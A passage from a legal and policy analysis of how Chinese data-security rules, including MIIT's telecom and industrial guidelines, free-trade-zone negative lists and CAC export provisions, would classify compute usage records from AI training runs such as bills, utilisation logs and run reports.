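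The rack count also depends on whether a "rack" is a physical cabinet or a unit of power. The draft says only "server racks", which most naturally means physical cabinets, so the count is probably 625. But the Beijing glossary measures small data centres in "standard racks", which usually represent 2.5 kilowatts each in Chinese statistics. If each accelerator, with its share of the server, draws 1.3 kilowatts, the cluster draws 26,000 kilowatts, or 10,400 standard racks, which is just over the threshold. An official who wanted to include the centre could argue for this higher figure.

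It is also unclear from the draft whether an operator with several sites should add up their racks. The threshold covers cloud platforms as well as data centres, and a platform can span many buildings. An operator that ran sixteen of these AI centres as one platform would have exactly 10,000 racks. Adding them up would make sense where a single scheduling system controls all the machines, because a leak from that system could expose the whole platform.

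If a centre is below both the rack and storage thresholds, its operator's value may decide whether it counts as key. A large listed cloud company is likely to be worth far more than 10 billion yuan, so its 625-rack centre would be key if it had a security grade of three or above. A start-up with the same building, chips and customer might be worth less and have few users. Its centre would then be key only if the authorities had designated it as critical infrastructure or identified it individually. Identical logs from the two centres could therefore receive different grades.

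These thresholds seem to reflect a telecom regulator's traditional concerns, such as a failure that cuts off millions of users or a leak from a huge store of data. They are much less suited to the risk that a foreign government might learn about AI training. A regulator could address this gap without rewriting the guideline, because the last entry on the list allows it to name an AI centre directly as a key facility.

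### What data about a key facility is important

Once a facility counts as key, the list of important data about it is long. Zhang and colleagues divide it into data on planning and construction and data on operation and maintenance:

| Listed data about a key facility | Compute usage records it might cover |
|---|---|
| Construction plans and detailed data on the machine rooms | None directly |
| Performance parameters | Hardware and speed in the (d) training-run report |
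| Procurement of key network equipment, storage, security products, databases and other important equipment, software and services | None directly, though the operator's equipment inventory comes close |
| Monitoring and analysis data | (c) utilisation logs |
| Resource data | (c) logs; (e) totals, if they show capacity |
| Operating information, maintenance strategies and important maintenance data | (c) logs; perhaps (d) |
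| Statistical analysis of operation and maintenance | (e) totals |

MIIT expects operators to keep some of this data. Under its guidance on customer data, operators that provide computing services should be able to monitor the use of computing power in real time and warn of abnormal use. They should also analyse statistics on how customers use storage and computing resources. Operators that sell or lease servers should keep an inventory with the brand, model, key performance parameters, purchase date and source of each device. A large operator that follows the guidance therefore produces monitoring data, resource data and procurement data, all of which the guideline lists as important.

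A foreign government might value the inventory more than any of the five records, though the inventory is not one of them. It would show which accelerators the operator had bought, when, and from whom, which is the information that officials enforcing chip export controls most want. A training-run report includes a small part of this information when it names the type of accelerator.

Summarising the data does not take it outside the guideline, because the draft's definition of important data covers derived as well as raw data. Hourly averages of power draw are derived data, as is a classifier's finding that a customer is doing a training run. Replacing detailed logs with averages helps less here than under the general test, because the list includes operating statistics as well as the readings behind them.

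The draft leaves some doubt about whether an item on the list is important automatically. As under the national standard, the operator considers the features of the data and then the harm that a leak or misuse could do. Four kinds of harm may justify an important grade:

- the loss of major economic data, causing huge losses to the country;
- an interruption or serious fault in public telecom and internet services, or a leak of important data;
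- harm to public safety or daily life that affects social stability;
- a leak of advanced Chinese technology.

The lists that follow have no such condition, and simply declare that data matching any item is important.

The lists are better read as covering an item only if it could also cause the harm in the definition. Read literally, they would cover the public web pages where many cloud companies show whether their services are working, since that is operating information about a key facility, and it would not be sensible to treat those pages as important data. Detailed logs from a key facility would usually meet the harm condition because they can reveal how the network works and when it is under strain, but a figure for last year's average occupancy might not.

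The definition covers data that "may endanger" national security or the public interest, whereas the State Council's Regulations require the danger to be direct. Since the Regulations rank higher and are more recent, an operator could argue that the definition should be read to require direct danger too. In the European Chamber's *Submitted Comments to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2024), a working group of European firms in China had already warned that such a broad and vague definition would cover general business data and raise companies' costs.

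### Unpublished statistics about core business

Even for operators without a key facility, the draft treats unpublished statistics derived from their business as important data if the statistics reflect the overall state of the national economy, the development of the telecom industry, the overall operation of core business, or an analysis of particular groups or more than a million users.

Renting out computing power can count as core business. A neighbouring item in the draft gives basic telecom services and the first category of value-added telecom services as examples of core business, and China's telecom catalogue puts data centres in the latter. An unpublished total of accelerator-hours is plainly a statistic, but it is unclear whose core business the total must reflect.

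If the rule meant each operator's own business, the monthly sales of a company with 50 racks would be important data, which seems far too broad. The draft introduces this group of data as reflecting the overall economic performance and core business of China's telecom sector, which suggests that the statistic must reveal something about the national market. A total for the entire fleet of one of the largest cloud companies might do so, but a small operator's total would not. On the other hand, the drafters set no revenue threshold for statistics, although they limited the neighbouring item, on unpublished strategies and major decisions, to companies with at least 10 billion yuan in revenue from core business.

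Operators that send usage totals abroad often include an explanation, such as a plan to double capacity the following year. If the operator is above the revenue threshold, the plan could be important data under that neighbouring item, even if the operator had already published the totals.

The rough scale of China's computing capacity is public because the government publishes information about it. For example, the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which MIIT issued with other departments, includes targets for 2023, 2024 and 2025. An operator's unpublished total would add to what is public mainly if it was recent or showed how much of the capacity customers were using.

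### Facility data and customer data

An operator could object, with good support from the draft, that the items on the list describe a facility and not its customers. Every item on planning, construction, operation and maintenance refers to key facilities and systems, and the draft introduces the whole group as data that reflects their overall development. It has no item for invoices, contracts or an individual customer's usage. This omission seems unlikely to be an oversight, since the draft does include large sets of personal information and analyses of more than a million users.

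The objection is convincing for most bills. The bill in the running example records a sale of 69.4 million accelerator-hours to one company that occupied about 5 per cent of the racks on the campus. A reader would learn very little from it about how the campus works or how busy the rest of it was.

This argument is less convincing if the customer rents the entire facility. In the stand-alone centre, 69.4 million accelerator-hours over 145 days is every hour that 20,000 accelerators could supply. The bill would show the centre's size and that it was fully let, which is much the same information as the centre's operating statistics. If the centre was a key facility, an official might reasonably grade the bill the same way as those statistics.

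This objection is weaker for utilisation logs. A power reading from a rented accelerator describes both the customer's job and the operator's machine. The operator collects it to keep the facility running, and the terms "monitoring" and "operating information" ordinarily cover data collected for that purpose. Deleting the customer's name would weaken the objection further, because the remaining record would describe only the facility. The operator's best remaining argument is that logs from a small part of a campus do not reflect its "overall" development. But that word appears in the introduction to the group, not in the rule on operating data, and 20,000 accelerators are a substantial part of any facility.

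MIIT makes a related distinction in its rules on customer data. Its circular of 13 January 2025 requires contracts to define each party's responsibilities for data security, according to China Law & Practice's *Circular on Strengthening the Protection of the Security of Customer Data* (2025). Under the accompanying guidance, an operator may not collect, use, transmit or provide customer data in any form without the customer's authorisation, unless another law or regulation provides otherwise. Before passing customer data to anyone else, the operator must tell the customer the purpose, method and scope of the transfer and the protective measures, and obtain authorisation.

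The guidance does not define customer data. It mostly discusses what customers store or process on the operator's machines, such as their training data sets. It also calls on operators to monitor the use of computing power, and does not mention consent for this monitoring. If usage logs were customer data, an operator would seem to need each customer's permission for monitoring that MIIT expects. The more natural reading is that customer data means the customer's content, and that logs of machine use belong to the operator.

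A training-run report can combine the operator's own data with customer data. The operator can take the dates, hardware and site from its own systems, but it may have to ask the customer for the total number of operations. A figure that the customer supplied in confidence is more plausibly customer data than a power reading is. An operator that wants to send such a report abroad would be wise to obtain the customer's authorisation, preferably in the original contract.

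Authorisation is separate from grading, however. The AI company can permit the operator to share its logs, but this does not make them less useful to an attacker or change their grade. The operator may also have promised not to disclose the company's bill, even if the bill is general data.

### Grades for the five records

These rules lead to the following grades under the guideline, before any other law applies:

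| Record | At a key facility | At another facility |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Customer identity file | General for one company; important for a register of more than a million people | The same |
| (b) Bill | General for one customer among many; doubtful if the customer rents the whole facility | General |
| (c) Utilisation logs | Probably important | Probably general |
| (d) Training-run report | Uncertain, leaning towards important if it gives the site and hardware | Probably general |
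| (e) Totals | Probably important if recent and unpublished | General, unless large enough to reflect the national market |

The grade of the identity file depends on how many people it covers. The draft treats personal information as important data if it covers more than a million people, or more than 100,000 people with "certain characteristics", a term it does not define. The AI company's file covers a few owners and staff contacts, far below both thresholds. A cloud company with 200,000 business customers and an average of five contacts for each would reach a million. A foreign authority's request for one file would therefore involve general data, but a request for the whole register could involve important data.

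The training-run report is harder to classify because it is so short. It does not describe the network or its weaknesses, and it concerns one customer's project. But a reader can calculate the cluster's sustained speed from the total compute and the dates. Combined with the accelerator model and the site, that speed is close to a performance parameter of part of a key facility. Leaving out the site and the hardware would weaken the case for grading the report as important, but would also make it much less useful to a foreign inspector.

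The guideline is stricter about usage totals than the general test in the national standard. Under the standard, there is only a weak case that a monthly total for a campus with many small tenants is important data. If the campus has more than 10,000 racks, the same total appears to be an operating statistic of a key facility under the guideline. To treat it as ordinary data, the operator would have to argue that a listed item is important data only if it could also cause harm. That argument is reasonable for an old or heavily rounded total, but riskier for one that shows current spare capacity.

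Some logs from smaller facilities may also be important data. The draft has separate items, which apply to data centres of any size, for major achievements in information and communications technology and for data from state research projects connected with national security.

### MIIT's grades and the filing of catalogues

The guideline works together with MIIT's trial measures on data security, which have applied since 1 January 2023. The measures were the first sector rules under the Data Security Law's grading system, according to Bird & Bird's *China to strengthen data security in industry and IT sectors*. They cover industrial, telecom and radio data, so MIIT supervises both the cloud operator in the running example and many of the manufacturers that rent its machines.

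The measures use the same three grades as the law, though China Briefing's *Finalized China Data Protection Measures for Industrial and Telecom Companies Released* translates the lowest as "ordinary". According to the industry bodies' compliance guide, important data becomes core data if the harm to national security or the public interest would be serious. Companies use the criteria in the measures to judge the harm to national security, the security of the industry and similar interests.

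The guide adds that data affecting only the data handler is generally not important data, and the telecom guideline contains a similar sentence. This exception is narrower than the national standard's, which also covers harm to individual citizens. It also fits a customer's bill poorly, because the data handler is the cloud operator, while a leak would mainly hurt the customer, here an AI company. The bill is general data because its disclosure would hardly endanger the country or the public, and the operator should give that reason instead of relying on the exception.

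The guideline leaves core data to other policy documents, and nothing in it suggests that the ordinary power and load readings in the example would count as core data.

Companies must do more than label their data internally. Mok (2023), in *Measures for the Administration of Data Security*, notes that data handlers have to file catalogues of their important and core data with the regulator. The compliance guide describes the process in four stages:

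1. At least once a year, the company makes an inventory of its data, recording the type, grade, scale, storage location and use of each item, and whether it leaves the country.
2. It identifies important data under the guideline for its sector.
3. It files a catalogue with the local regulator, for example by 30 September each year.
4. The regulator reviews the catalogue. If it does not accept the catalogue, the company has to correct it or repeat the identification.

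A catalogue describes the data and how the company handles and protects it. In the example, the operator might list its utilisation logs as one item, with their volume and location, and its monthly totals as another. Filing the catalogue lets the regulator challenge the operator's grades. If an operator left out the logs of a 12,000-rack campus, the regulator would probably ask about them.

Companies must also update the catalogue within three months if the type or scale of their important data changes by 30 per cent or more. This could be a nuisance for operators that keep logs. An operator that filed with 180 days of readings and deleted nothing would have 30 per cent more data after another 54 days. Deleting the oldest readings each day would keep the volume steady, but the guide also lists destroying important data as a change to report. A sensible regulator would presumably accept an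 entry that described the daily deletion in advance.

Ma (2022) reports in *Data must go through security assessment before leaving China* that, under the trial measures, important and core data collected in China must stay there unless it passes a security assessment. An operator that enters its logs in the catalogue therefore limits its ability to send them abroad. This gives it a commercial reason to grade them as general data where it can, but it also has a reason to list them, because it could be penalised for leaving out data that belongs in the catalogue. The separate rules on designation determine whether a match with the published guideline is enough to trigger the assessment before the regulator has confirmed the grade.

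## Records of AI training runs

Both the operator of a data centre and the AI developer that rents its machines can report on a training run. In the running example, the operator can see that 20,000 accelerators worked for 145 days. The developer also knows the model's design, the make-up of its training data, the settings used and the model's test scores. A bare run report, such as record (d), gives only the total operations, dates, hardware and site. A technical run report adds information about the model itself.

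MIIT's guideline for industrial data is more relevant to a software company's research files than its telecom guideline, which has little relevance to them. The negative lists of free-trade zones are also more relevant, since Beijing's list has a section on AI.

### How negative lists work

Article 6 of the CAC's 2024 provisions on cross-border data flows lets each free-trade zone write its own "negative list" of data that still needs an export procedure. Wang and Yan name three such procedures in *适时、适度、适配* (2025): the outbound security assessment, a standard contract for personal information, and certification for personal information protection. Only the assessment matters for a run report, which contains little or no personal information. Each zone must follow the national grading system, obtain approval from the provincial cyberspace commission, and file its list with the CAC and the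 National Data Administration. Tianjin published a list in May 2024 and Beijing in August 2024. Seven provinces had set up a negative list system by August 2025, according to Lusheng Law Firm's *The Negative List System For Cross-Border Data Transfer In Free Trade Zones* (2025).

Each list covers only certain industries or fields. Guangdong authorities set out the consequences most clearly, in Article 10 of their measures on negative lists:

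| Position of the data | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| In a covered field and on the list | Complete the procedure that the list requires |
| In a covered field but not on the list | No export procedure |
| In a field that the list does not cover | Follow the national rules |

If the list does not cover a company's field, the company still needs an assessment to export important data, just like a company outside the zone, even though its data is not on the list.

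Officials keep some control over data that is off the list. Under Beijing's measures on negative lists, in force since May 2026, a company files an application form and a written undertaking with its district. The district has 10 working days to review them, and the municipal departments have another 10. The company then learns whether its data is on the list, off it or outside its scope, and the answer is valid for three years. Officials may later check what the company sent, and they can add data to the list if its export might affect national security. Guangdong's process is lighter because the company makes its own judgement and reports the transfer to the authority for its zone.

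Beijing's measures exclude core data from the negative list. The measures apply to organisations registered in the city, wherever their computers are, so a Beijing AI company could probably use the list for records of a training run it carried out in another province.

### The AI section of Beijing's list

The 2024 list from the Beijing Municipal Government has a section called "AI training data", alongside others on cars, medicine, civil aviation and retail. Three of its entries concern important data, which a company may send abroad only after an assessment:

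- high-value sensitive data related to the industry's competitiveness, which a company collects or produces during research and development;
- audio, images and text whose content could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health;
- data that falls under the export-control or technology-export rules, a separate body of law.

The competitiveness entry lists model training, algorithm development and product testing as settings where such data arises. Its examples are algorithm source code, key component data, control programs, foundation model data, data-mining results and test data.

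One note below the table limits the section to AI companies that send training data abroad as text, speech or images, but not video. A second note narrows it further by defining training data as the personal information and important data in the sets of input samples used to train a machine-learning model.

The notes and the table are not fully consistent. The source code of an AI algorithm is not an input sample, and neither is a control program. Other examples could refer to samples. "Test data" might mean the samples a developer holds back to test a model, and "foundation model data" might mean the text that goes into one. Either the drafters forgot their definition when they wrote the examples, or they used "training data" loosely for everything a company produces while training a model.

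### Whether a bare run report falls inside

Suppose the AI company in the example is registered in Beijing and wants to send a foreign regulator a one-page bare report on its training run.

An official who wanted to include this page could start with the competitiveness entry. That entry names model training, and the company produced the figures during training. The list does not define "foundation model data", which could easily cover data about a foundation model as well as data that goes into one. The figures also bear on competitiveness, because total computation is one of the main things rivals and foreign governments want to know about a new model. If the section covered only input samples, the reference to source code would have almost no effect, and officials do not usually interpret their own rules in a way that makes them ineffective.

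The company could reply that the section's only definition is the one in the notes, and that a report on a run is not a sample. Even without the notes, a bare report would not help somebody copy a product, unlike the list's examples and most of those in Annex G of the national standard. The entry also requires the data to be "high-value" and "sensitive", and a figure the company has already announced at a product launch is hardly sensitive.

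The company has the better argument, at least on the wording. The title, both notes and most of the section's other entries concern the content of data sets. Those entries set thresholds for personal information in audio, images and text. The reference to source code is an exception, and it does not justify applying the section to reports it does not mention.

However, winning this argument would not help the company much. If the notes limit the whole section to input samples, the run report belongs to a field that the list does not cover. The report then falls in the bottom row of Guangdong's table instead of the middle one, and whether it needs an assessment depends on the national rules. To send the report freely under the list, the company would have to argue that the field includes training records but that the competitiveness entry does not cover this one. That is possible, since an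 entry can be narrower than its field, but the company could not rely on the notes, which are its best evidence.

The cloud operator would have even more trouble using the list, because the section applies to companies in the AI field and the list has no section on cloud services or data centres. If the operator sends the report, the telecom guideline is the natural one to consult.

The company can describe the report through Beijing's filing procedure and ask how it is classified. It can normally expect an answer within about a month. Written confirmation that the data is not on the list would help the company more than any argument about the notes.

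The annex to Beijing's measures suggests how officials might think about a report outside the AI section. It guides them in identifying important data where a sector's national regulator has set no clear standard. The annex repeats the phrase about high-value data and competitiveness but applies it beyond training data, including to data from business management. Its examples for the electronics industry include the design of major computing equipment and the share of important electronic components made in China. One run on Chinese accelerators would reveal little about that share, far less than an operator's totals broken down by type of chip.

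### Reports that describe the model

A technical run report is much closer to the list's examples:

| Information in the report | Closest example in the AI section |
|---|---|
| Total operations, dates, hardware, site | None, unless "foundation model data" is very broad |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Foundation model data; key component data |
| Training settings and code | Algorithm source code; control programs |
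| Sources and proportions of the training data | Foundation model data; data-mining results |
| Evaluation results | Test data |

The company could still base an argument on the notes, since a description of a data set is not the data set itself. The argument would be risky, though, because a detailed account of a model's architecture and training settings could save a competitor months of experiments and seems as good an example as any of high-value data from research and development.

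Developers commonly estimate the operations in a language-model training run as six times the number of parameters, multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A total of 10^26 operations therefore gives only the product of the two, about 1.7×10^25. The model could have a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text, or half a trillion parameters and 33 trillion tokens. If the company also reports the number of parameters, a reader can estimate the amount of training text.

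Evaluation results vary more in sensitivity. A public benchmark score that the company has already advertised is not sensitive, but results from internal tests, such as tests of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, might be very sensitive. A foreign safety regulator would probably want those internal results most.

The basic report would be enough for many of the proposed international schemes. The American proposal of 2024 also asked how the developer would secure the finished model, and a detailed answer could create a separate problem by helping an attacker. A company that wants to share a report abroad has good reason to put each such addition in a separate document, so that a dispute over one does not delay the rest.

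### Later editions and other zones

On 11 May 2026, Beijing issued a new edition of its negative list for data exports and extended the system from the free-trade zone to the whole city (Beijing Municipal Government, *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing*, 2026). The new list, labelled the 2025 edition despite its 2026 release, adds medical devices, autonomous driving, trade and logistics, and banking, which brings the total to nine fields (Beijing Municipal Government, *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*). Cloud services and computing power are not among them.

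The AI section has barely changed. It has the same examples, the same reference to model training and the same definition of training data as input samples, but the entry on export controls is now a note. The drafters had almost two years to resolve the conflict between the examples and the notes, and did not. They may have seen few filings that raised the question, or they may be content to decide it case by case.

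Other sections of the new edition are more specific. The autonomous-driving section covers algorithm files, source code, algorithm parameters, training data and feature data where these affect national technological strength or international competitiveness, but it does not mention the amount of computation used. The car section covers research data on key components but exempts the model number, code and type of a finished design. By analogy, a bare run report seems closer to the exempt details than to the covered research data, although the comparison is imperfect because car makers print model numbers on their products and AI companies often keep their computing totals secret.

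The list's trade and logistics section covers customs data from leading firms in fields such as AI and chip manufacturing, if a business handles a quarter of such a firm's import and export records in a year or more than 1,000 of its shipments. A customs broker that clears an AI company's imported accelerators might therefore need an assessment before it sends those records abroad. The list has no matching entry for data on how the company then uses the accelerators.

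Shanghai's negative list also now applies citywide, as of 24 April 2026 according to China Briefing (2026). Shanghai authorities' *中国（上海）自由贸易试验区及临港新片区、国家服务业扩大开放综合试点地区（上海）数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）* covers reinsurance, international shipping, commerce and meteorology. A Shanghai AI company cannot use it for a run report, because data from all other fields falls under the national rules. China Briefing suggests that companies whose data is outside the listed categories may benefit from simpler procedures, but this applies only if their field is on the list. Operators of critical information infrastructure cannot use the list at all.

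Shanghai's only entry on AI is in the meteorology section. It treats AI data sets built from sensitive weather data as important, but exempts weather models and the data sets they produce. Weather models are a special case because many countries share forecasts. Still, the entry bases sensitivity on the data that goes into a model, as do the notes to Beijing's AI section.

Negative lists elsewhere reflect local trade. China Daily's *Guangxi FTZ unveils data exit negative list* (2025) reports that the list for Guangxi, which borders Vietnam, covers four fields: geographical and weather services, company credit, live e-commerce and audiovisual production. Chongqing's list deals with smart vehicles, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing issues negative list on data outflows* (2025).

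Guangdong could matter more to AI companies than either. Its measures allow companies in its zones, which include parts of Shenzhen, to refer to lists that other zones have formally published. A Shenzhen developer might therefore invoke the AI section of Beijing's list, though that section is ambiguous. Beijing is more cautious and reviews another zone's list for risk before letting local companies rely on it.

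Guangdong's measures also give treaties that China has joined precedence over domestic law where the two differ, except for clauses on which China has made a reservation. Shanghai's 2024 list contained the same rule, but the 2025 edition omits it. If China ever joined a treaty on sharing compute usage records, companies in Guangdong's zones could at least cite this local rule.

### The industrial guideline

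Most Chinese AI developers work outside the fields covered by the negative lists or would gain little from them, so MIIT's guideline for industrial data, YD/T 4981-2024, is likely to matter more. MLex's *China unveils new standards for identifying important data in industrial sector* (2025) reports that a state research centre for industrial information security released the guideline in the summer of 2025. Its 20 sectors include electronics as well as software and IT services. *An Overview of the Developments in China's Data Security and Important Data* (Zhou, Gao and Zhao, 2026) reports that it covers data from research, design, platform operation and application services. An AI company that trains models on its own or rented machines can easily fall under the guideline as a software firm.

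Zhou and colleagues list four general grounds for treating data as important, any one of which is enough:

- it involves state secrets, or is unclassified material that goes into classified documents;
- it concerns national security, including economic, technological, network and AI security;
- it is core data on the development of an industry, such as its competitiveness, supply chain or safe production;
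- it contains core technology, designs, methods or source code for export-controlled products.

The guideline adds criteria for individual sectors. Its general grounds include nothing as specific as the telecom guideline's threshold of 10,000 racks, so a developer has to argue from broad terms.

The meaning of "AI security" is as uncertain here as in the national standard. "Technological security" is broader, and an official might argue that a report on one of the country's largest training runs reveals China's technological strength. That argument would be easier to defend for a collection of such reports.

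For the industry ground, Zhou and colleagues give more useful examples: key process parameters in the chemical industry and data on core points in the automotive supply chain. In a chemical plant, a process parameter might be the temperature or pressure at which a reaction works best. The nearest equivalents in AI are the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate and the order in which the developer feeds in different kinds of text. These settings belong in a technical report. The total number of operations is more like the plant's electricity bill, which shows the scale of production but not how to make the product.

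The hardware field is more sensitive because it reveals information about the supply chain. It could lead a foreign official to investigate how the company obtained American accelerators that need an export licence, or show that a domestic supplier could deliver 20,000 of its own. Replacing the chip's name with a general description, such as "data-centre accelerators", would remove most of this information, but would again make the record somewhat less useful to a foreign verifier.

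A bare report on an ordinary commercial run is probably general data under the industrial guideline, though less clearly so if it names the hardware. A technical report on a leading model is probably important data. Two companies could also grade the same run report differently. The operator of a 12,000-rack campus has to consider whether the report reveals the performance of a key telecom facility, while the developer considers whether it reveals core data on the software industry. MIIT supervises both companies and would be unlikely to welcome the developer exporting a report that the operator had classed as important.

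### A more precise model from the car industry

Carmakers had similar problems with vague categories until 3 February 2026, when eight government departments, led by MIIT, published guidance on exporting automotive data. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) count 27 categories of data, 51 individual items and 29 rules for deciding when an item is important in *行稳致远*, an analysis by the law firm Han Kun. Huld stresses in *China’s New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines* that the guidance is not a simple catalogue, since a company first finds its business activity and type of data in a table, then checks whether the data meets the rule beside it.

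Many of the rules set numerical thresholds. Simulation and test data can count as important if it draws on 2,000 hours of raw video or 10 million images. Traffic data counts if it reflects economic activity in a prefecture or larger area over at least 30 days. Network plans for a connected-car platform count if the platform serves a million vehicles. Design files have no numerical threshold, but they can count if they come from a major state research programme or contain technology on an export-control list. A company can check most of these criteria against its own records, without predicting how a foreign government might use the data.

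The guidance also contains the most detailed Chinese rules on AI training in any industry. DLA Piper (2026) lists algorithms, training data and feature data under automated driving, but not the amount of computation. If a carmaker reported only the operations, dates and hardware of a training run for its driving model, no item in the table would describe the report.

One of the guidance's 29 rules covers technical results that may affect national technological security or the industry's competitiveness, and it has no threshold. Duan and colleagues note that no technical catalogue or figure supports this rule, and they advise companies to analyse each case and consult the regulator if necessary. The guidance also has a catch-all for unlisted scenarios that meet the rules. Eight departments with years of experience of the car industry could not set a threshold for competitiveness, so a future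 rule for AI would probably lack one too.

Such a rule could still settle many easy cases. It could treat a run report as important if the run had state research funding, if the customer was a defence firm, or if a set of reports covered more than a certain number of accelerators. If that number were, say, 100,000, the report in the running example, which concerns one commercial run, would meet none of these conditions. Huld expects other critical industries to receive detailed guidance after the car industry, but the AI and cloud industries do not have it yet.

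### Charging networks as an analogy

Charging data is the listed category closest to compute usage records. A charging company, like a cloud operator, sells the use of electrical equipment by time or quantity, keeps an account for each customer, and monitors its machines. Charging data also attracts foreign interest. Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data* (2026) mentions operational data from China's charging infrastructure as one subject of talks between China and the European Union on data flows.

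The entry on charging networks in Beijing's 2024 list, which includes billing and usage data, had no minimum size. The new edition adds running time to the examples but limits the entry to charging points and stations with a certain share of a region, without stating the share. The national guidance goes further and splits the data up:

| Charging data in the national guidance | When it becomes important | Nearest compute usage record |
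|---|---|---|
| Account, start and end times, site, quantity and fee | The company has sent abroad data on at least 1 million people since 1 January | (a) identity file; (b) bill |
| Power, current, voltage, battery temperature and condition | It comes from at least 100,000 vehicles operating in China | (c) utilisation logs |
| Location of charging facilities | It involves sensitive sites such as defence firms or government bodies | Site in the (d) training-run report |

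The thresholds support the view that one customer's bill is general data. The drafters decided that records with almost the same fields as a cloud bill were important only in very large numbers. They were stricter about machine readings, which count as important data from 100,000 vehicles. This is consistent with the telecom guideline, which gives more weight to logs than to invoices. Beijing's separate test of regional share supports treating a large operator's totals as more sensitive than a small one's.

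The analogy is weaker for large training runs. A single driver's charging session reveals nothing about China's economy or technology, so it makes sense for a threshold to count people and vehicles. Computing power is far more concentrated. The bill for 69.4 million accelerator-hours has one customer, so a rule that counted customers would treat it the same as a bill for one chip rented for an afternoon. A threshold for AI would have to count accelerators or operations.

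## How data is formally designated as important data

A record can match an entry in MIIT's telecom or industrial guideline and still not need approval before it leaves China. Since March 2024, important data has needed an outbound security assessment only once an authority has told the data handler that the data is important or has announced this publicly. Lawyers disagree about whether the guidelines themselves count as such an announcement. The disagreement matters most for large data centres' utilisation logs and totals, the compute usage records most likely to match the telecom guideline.

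### The change of March 2024

Article 4 of the CAC's 2022 measures required data handlers to apply for an assessment before sending important data abroad. It made no exception for data that no authority had classified, so exporters had to apply the measures' broad definition to their own files. They risked exporting data illegally if they graded it too low, and could submit ordinary invoices for a national-security review if they graded it too high.

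The CAC changed this in its provisions on cross-border data flows, which took effect on 22 March 2024. In Hao's (2024) translation, *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, Article 2 first requires data handlers to identify and declare important data under the relevant rules. It then exempts them from applying for an assessment of data "as important data" if the relevant departments or regions have neither told them it is important nor publicly announced it as such. Article 13 gives the provisions priority over the 2022 measures where they differ. CMS's *China relaxes Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules with New Provisions* counts the guidance on important data among that year's main relaxations.

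Under the 2022 measures, the operator's lawyers would have had to predict whether an official would think that a leak of the bill in the running example, which records one customer's 69.4 million accelerator-hours, might harm the economy. Now they can check for a notice or an announcement, and if there is neither, the operator can send the bill abroad without an assessment.

The exemption in Article 2 covers only assessment "as important data." A cloud company that exports its whole customer register may still need an assessment because of the number of people in it, and the secrecy and export-control laws apply regardless. Article 2 does not mention core data, for which MIIT's trial measures also require an assessment.

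### How the authorities make catalogues

Under Article 29 of the State Council's 2024 Regulations, in Sabio's translation, a national data security coordination mechanism arranges for government departments to draw up catalogues of important data. Each region and department then determines the specific catalogue for its own territory or industry. Data handlers identify and declare their important data under state rules. Finally, once an authority confirms that data is important, it must promptly notify the handler or announce this publicly.

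MIIT's trial measures add more detail for telecom and industrial companies. MIIT draws up a catalogue for the whole sector, and its local offices draw up regional ones. Zhong Lun's *Overview Of MIIT's New Rules Regarding Data Security* explains that companies base their own catalogues on the official one and other relevant rules. According to Bird & Bird, the local office has 20 working days to review a company's filing and decide whether to issue a certificate. If it rejects the filing, the company has 15 working days to refile.

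Bird & Bird expected MIIT to publish its official catalogues soon after it released the measures in December 2022. But when the CAC gave examples of published sector rules in May 2025, the two from MIIT were guidelines for identifying important data, not catalogues.

China has no unified catalogue of important data that an operator could check for accelerator logs. Arnold & Porter's *China Issues Further Clarifications on Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules* (2025) reports that authorities in various industries are still working out which data is important. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the system as "spotty" and warns that companies may export important data without realising it.

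### The duty to identify and file

For important data, a company first has to file its catalogue for review. If it wants to export data that the regulator has confirmed as important, it then applies to the CAC, whose reviewers examine the proposed export but not the data's grade. Some foreign companies have taken the exemption in Article 2 to mean that they can do nothing until a regulator contacts them. In *Navigating China's new guidelines for exporting 'important data'*, Livingston and Nunlist call this a misreading, which they think arose because the regulator does directly notify operators of critical information infrastructure of their status.

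Livingston and Nunlist also cite an official in the Tianjin free-trade zone who told companies to be "proactive" in reporting important data. The official relied on the first sentence of Article 2, which contains the duty to identify and declare.

A company's first submission may include general data, so that the authority can approve the whole grading. The operator in the running example could list its bills as general data and its utilisation logs as important data, and see whether the local office agreed. A favourable reply about the bills would be useful evidence if another official later questioned their export. The disadvantage is that the office will very likely confirm the logs as important data if the operator lists them that way.

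Under Article 57 of the Regulations, the authorities can fine a handler between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan for failing to identify and declare important data. If the handler refuses to correct the failure, or the consequences are serious, the fine rises to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan, and the authorities may suspend the business or revoke its licence. A large operator would worry much more about losing its licence than about the fine, since the bill in the running example would be 694 million yuan at an assumed price of 10 yuan an hour.

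Handlers of important data must also put a member of the management team in charge of data security, assess the risks before giving important data to anyone else, and carry out a yearly risk assessment that covers any transfers abroad. Detailed rules on the yearly assessment took effect on 20 August 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* explains that companies must file the report within 20 working days of finishing the assessment and keep it for at least three years. It also notes that a company can comply only if it already knows which of its data is important. An operator that had never graded its logs would therefore have trouble with the yearly assessment as well as with filing.

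### The CAC's answers of 2025 and 2026

The CAC has explained the system in several published Q&As. When asked in April 2025 how to identify important data, it referred to the definition in the Regulations and to Annex G of GB/T 43697-2024. Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy* translates the answer as saying that the annex provides "methods for identifying important data". Handlers may use laws, technical standards and other criteria to identify and declare important data.

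China Briefing's *Cross-Border Data Transfers Official Q&A (II)* (2025) lists the sector rules that the CAC, in its answers of 30 May 2025, named as already published: MIIT's guidelines for the industrial and telecom sectors, a guideline on geographic information, and measures on statistical data. Regulators in other sectors may communicate their rules through meetings, internal documents or direct notices.

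The same answers protect companies in two respects, under different conditions. Zhou and colleagues give the fullest account:

| What the company is protected from | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Penalties for failing to identify, file and specially protect important data | The sector has no standard or filing rule, and no authority has told the company to identify or file important data |
| Having to apply for an assessment, and penalties for illegally exporting important data | No authority has notified the company that the data is important or publicly designated it as such |

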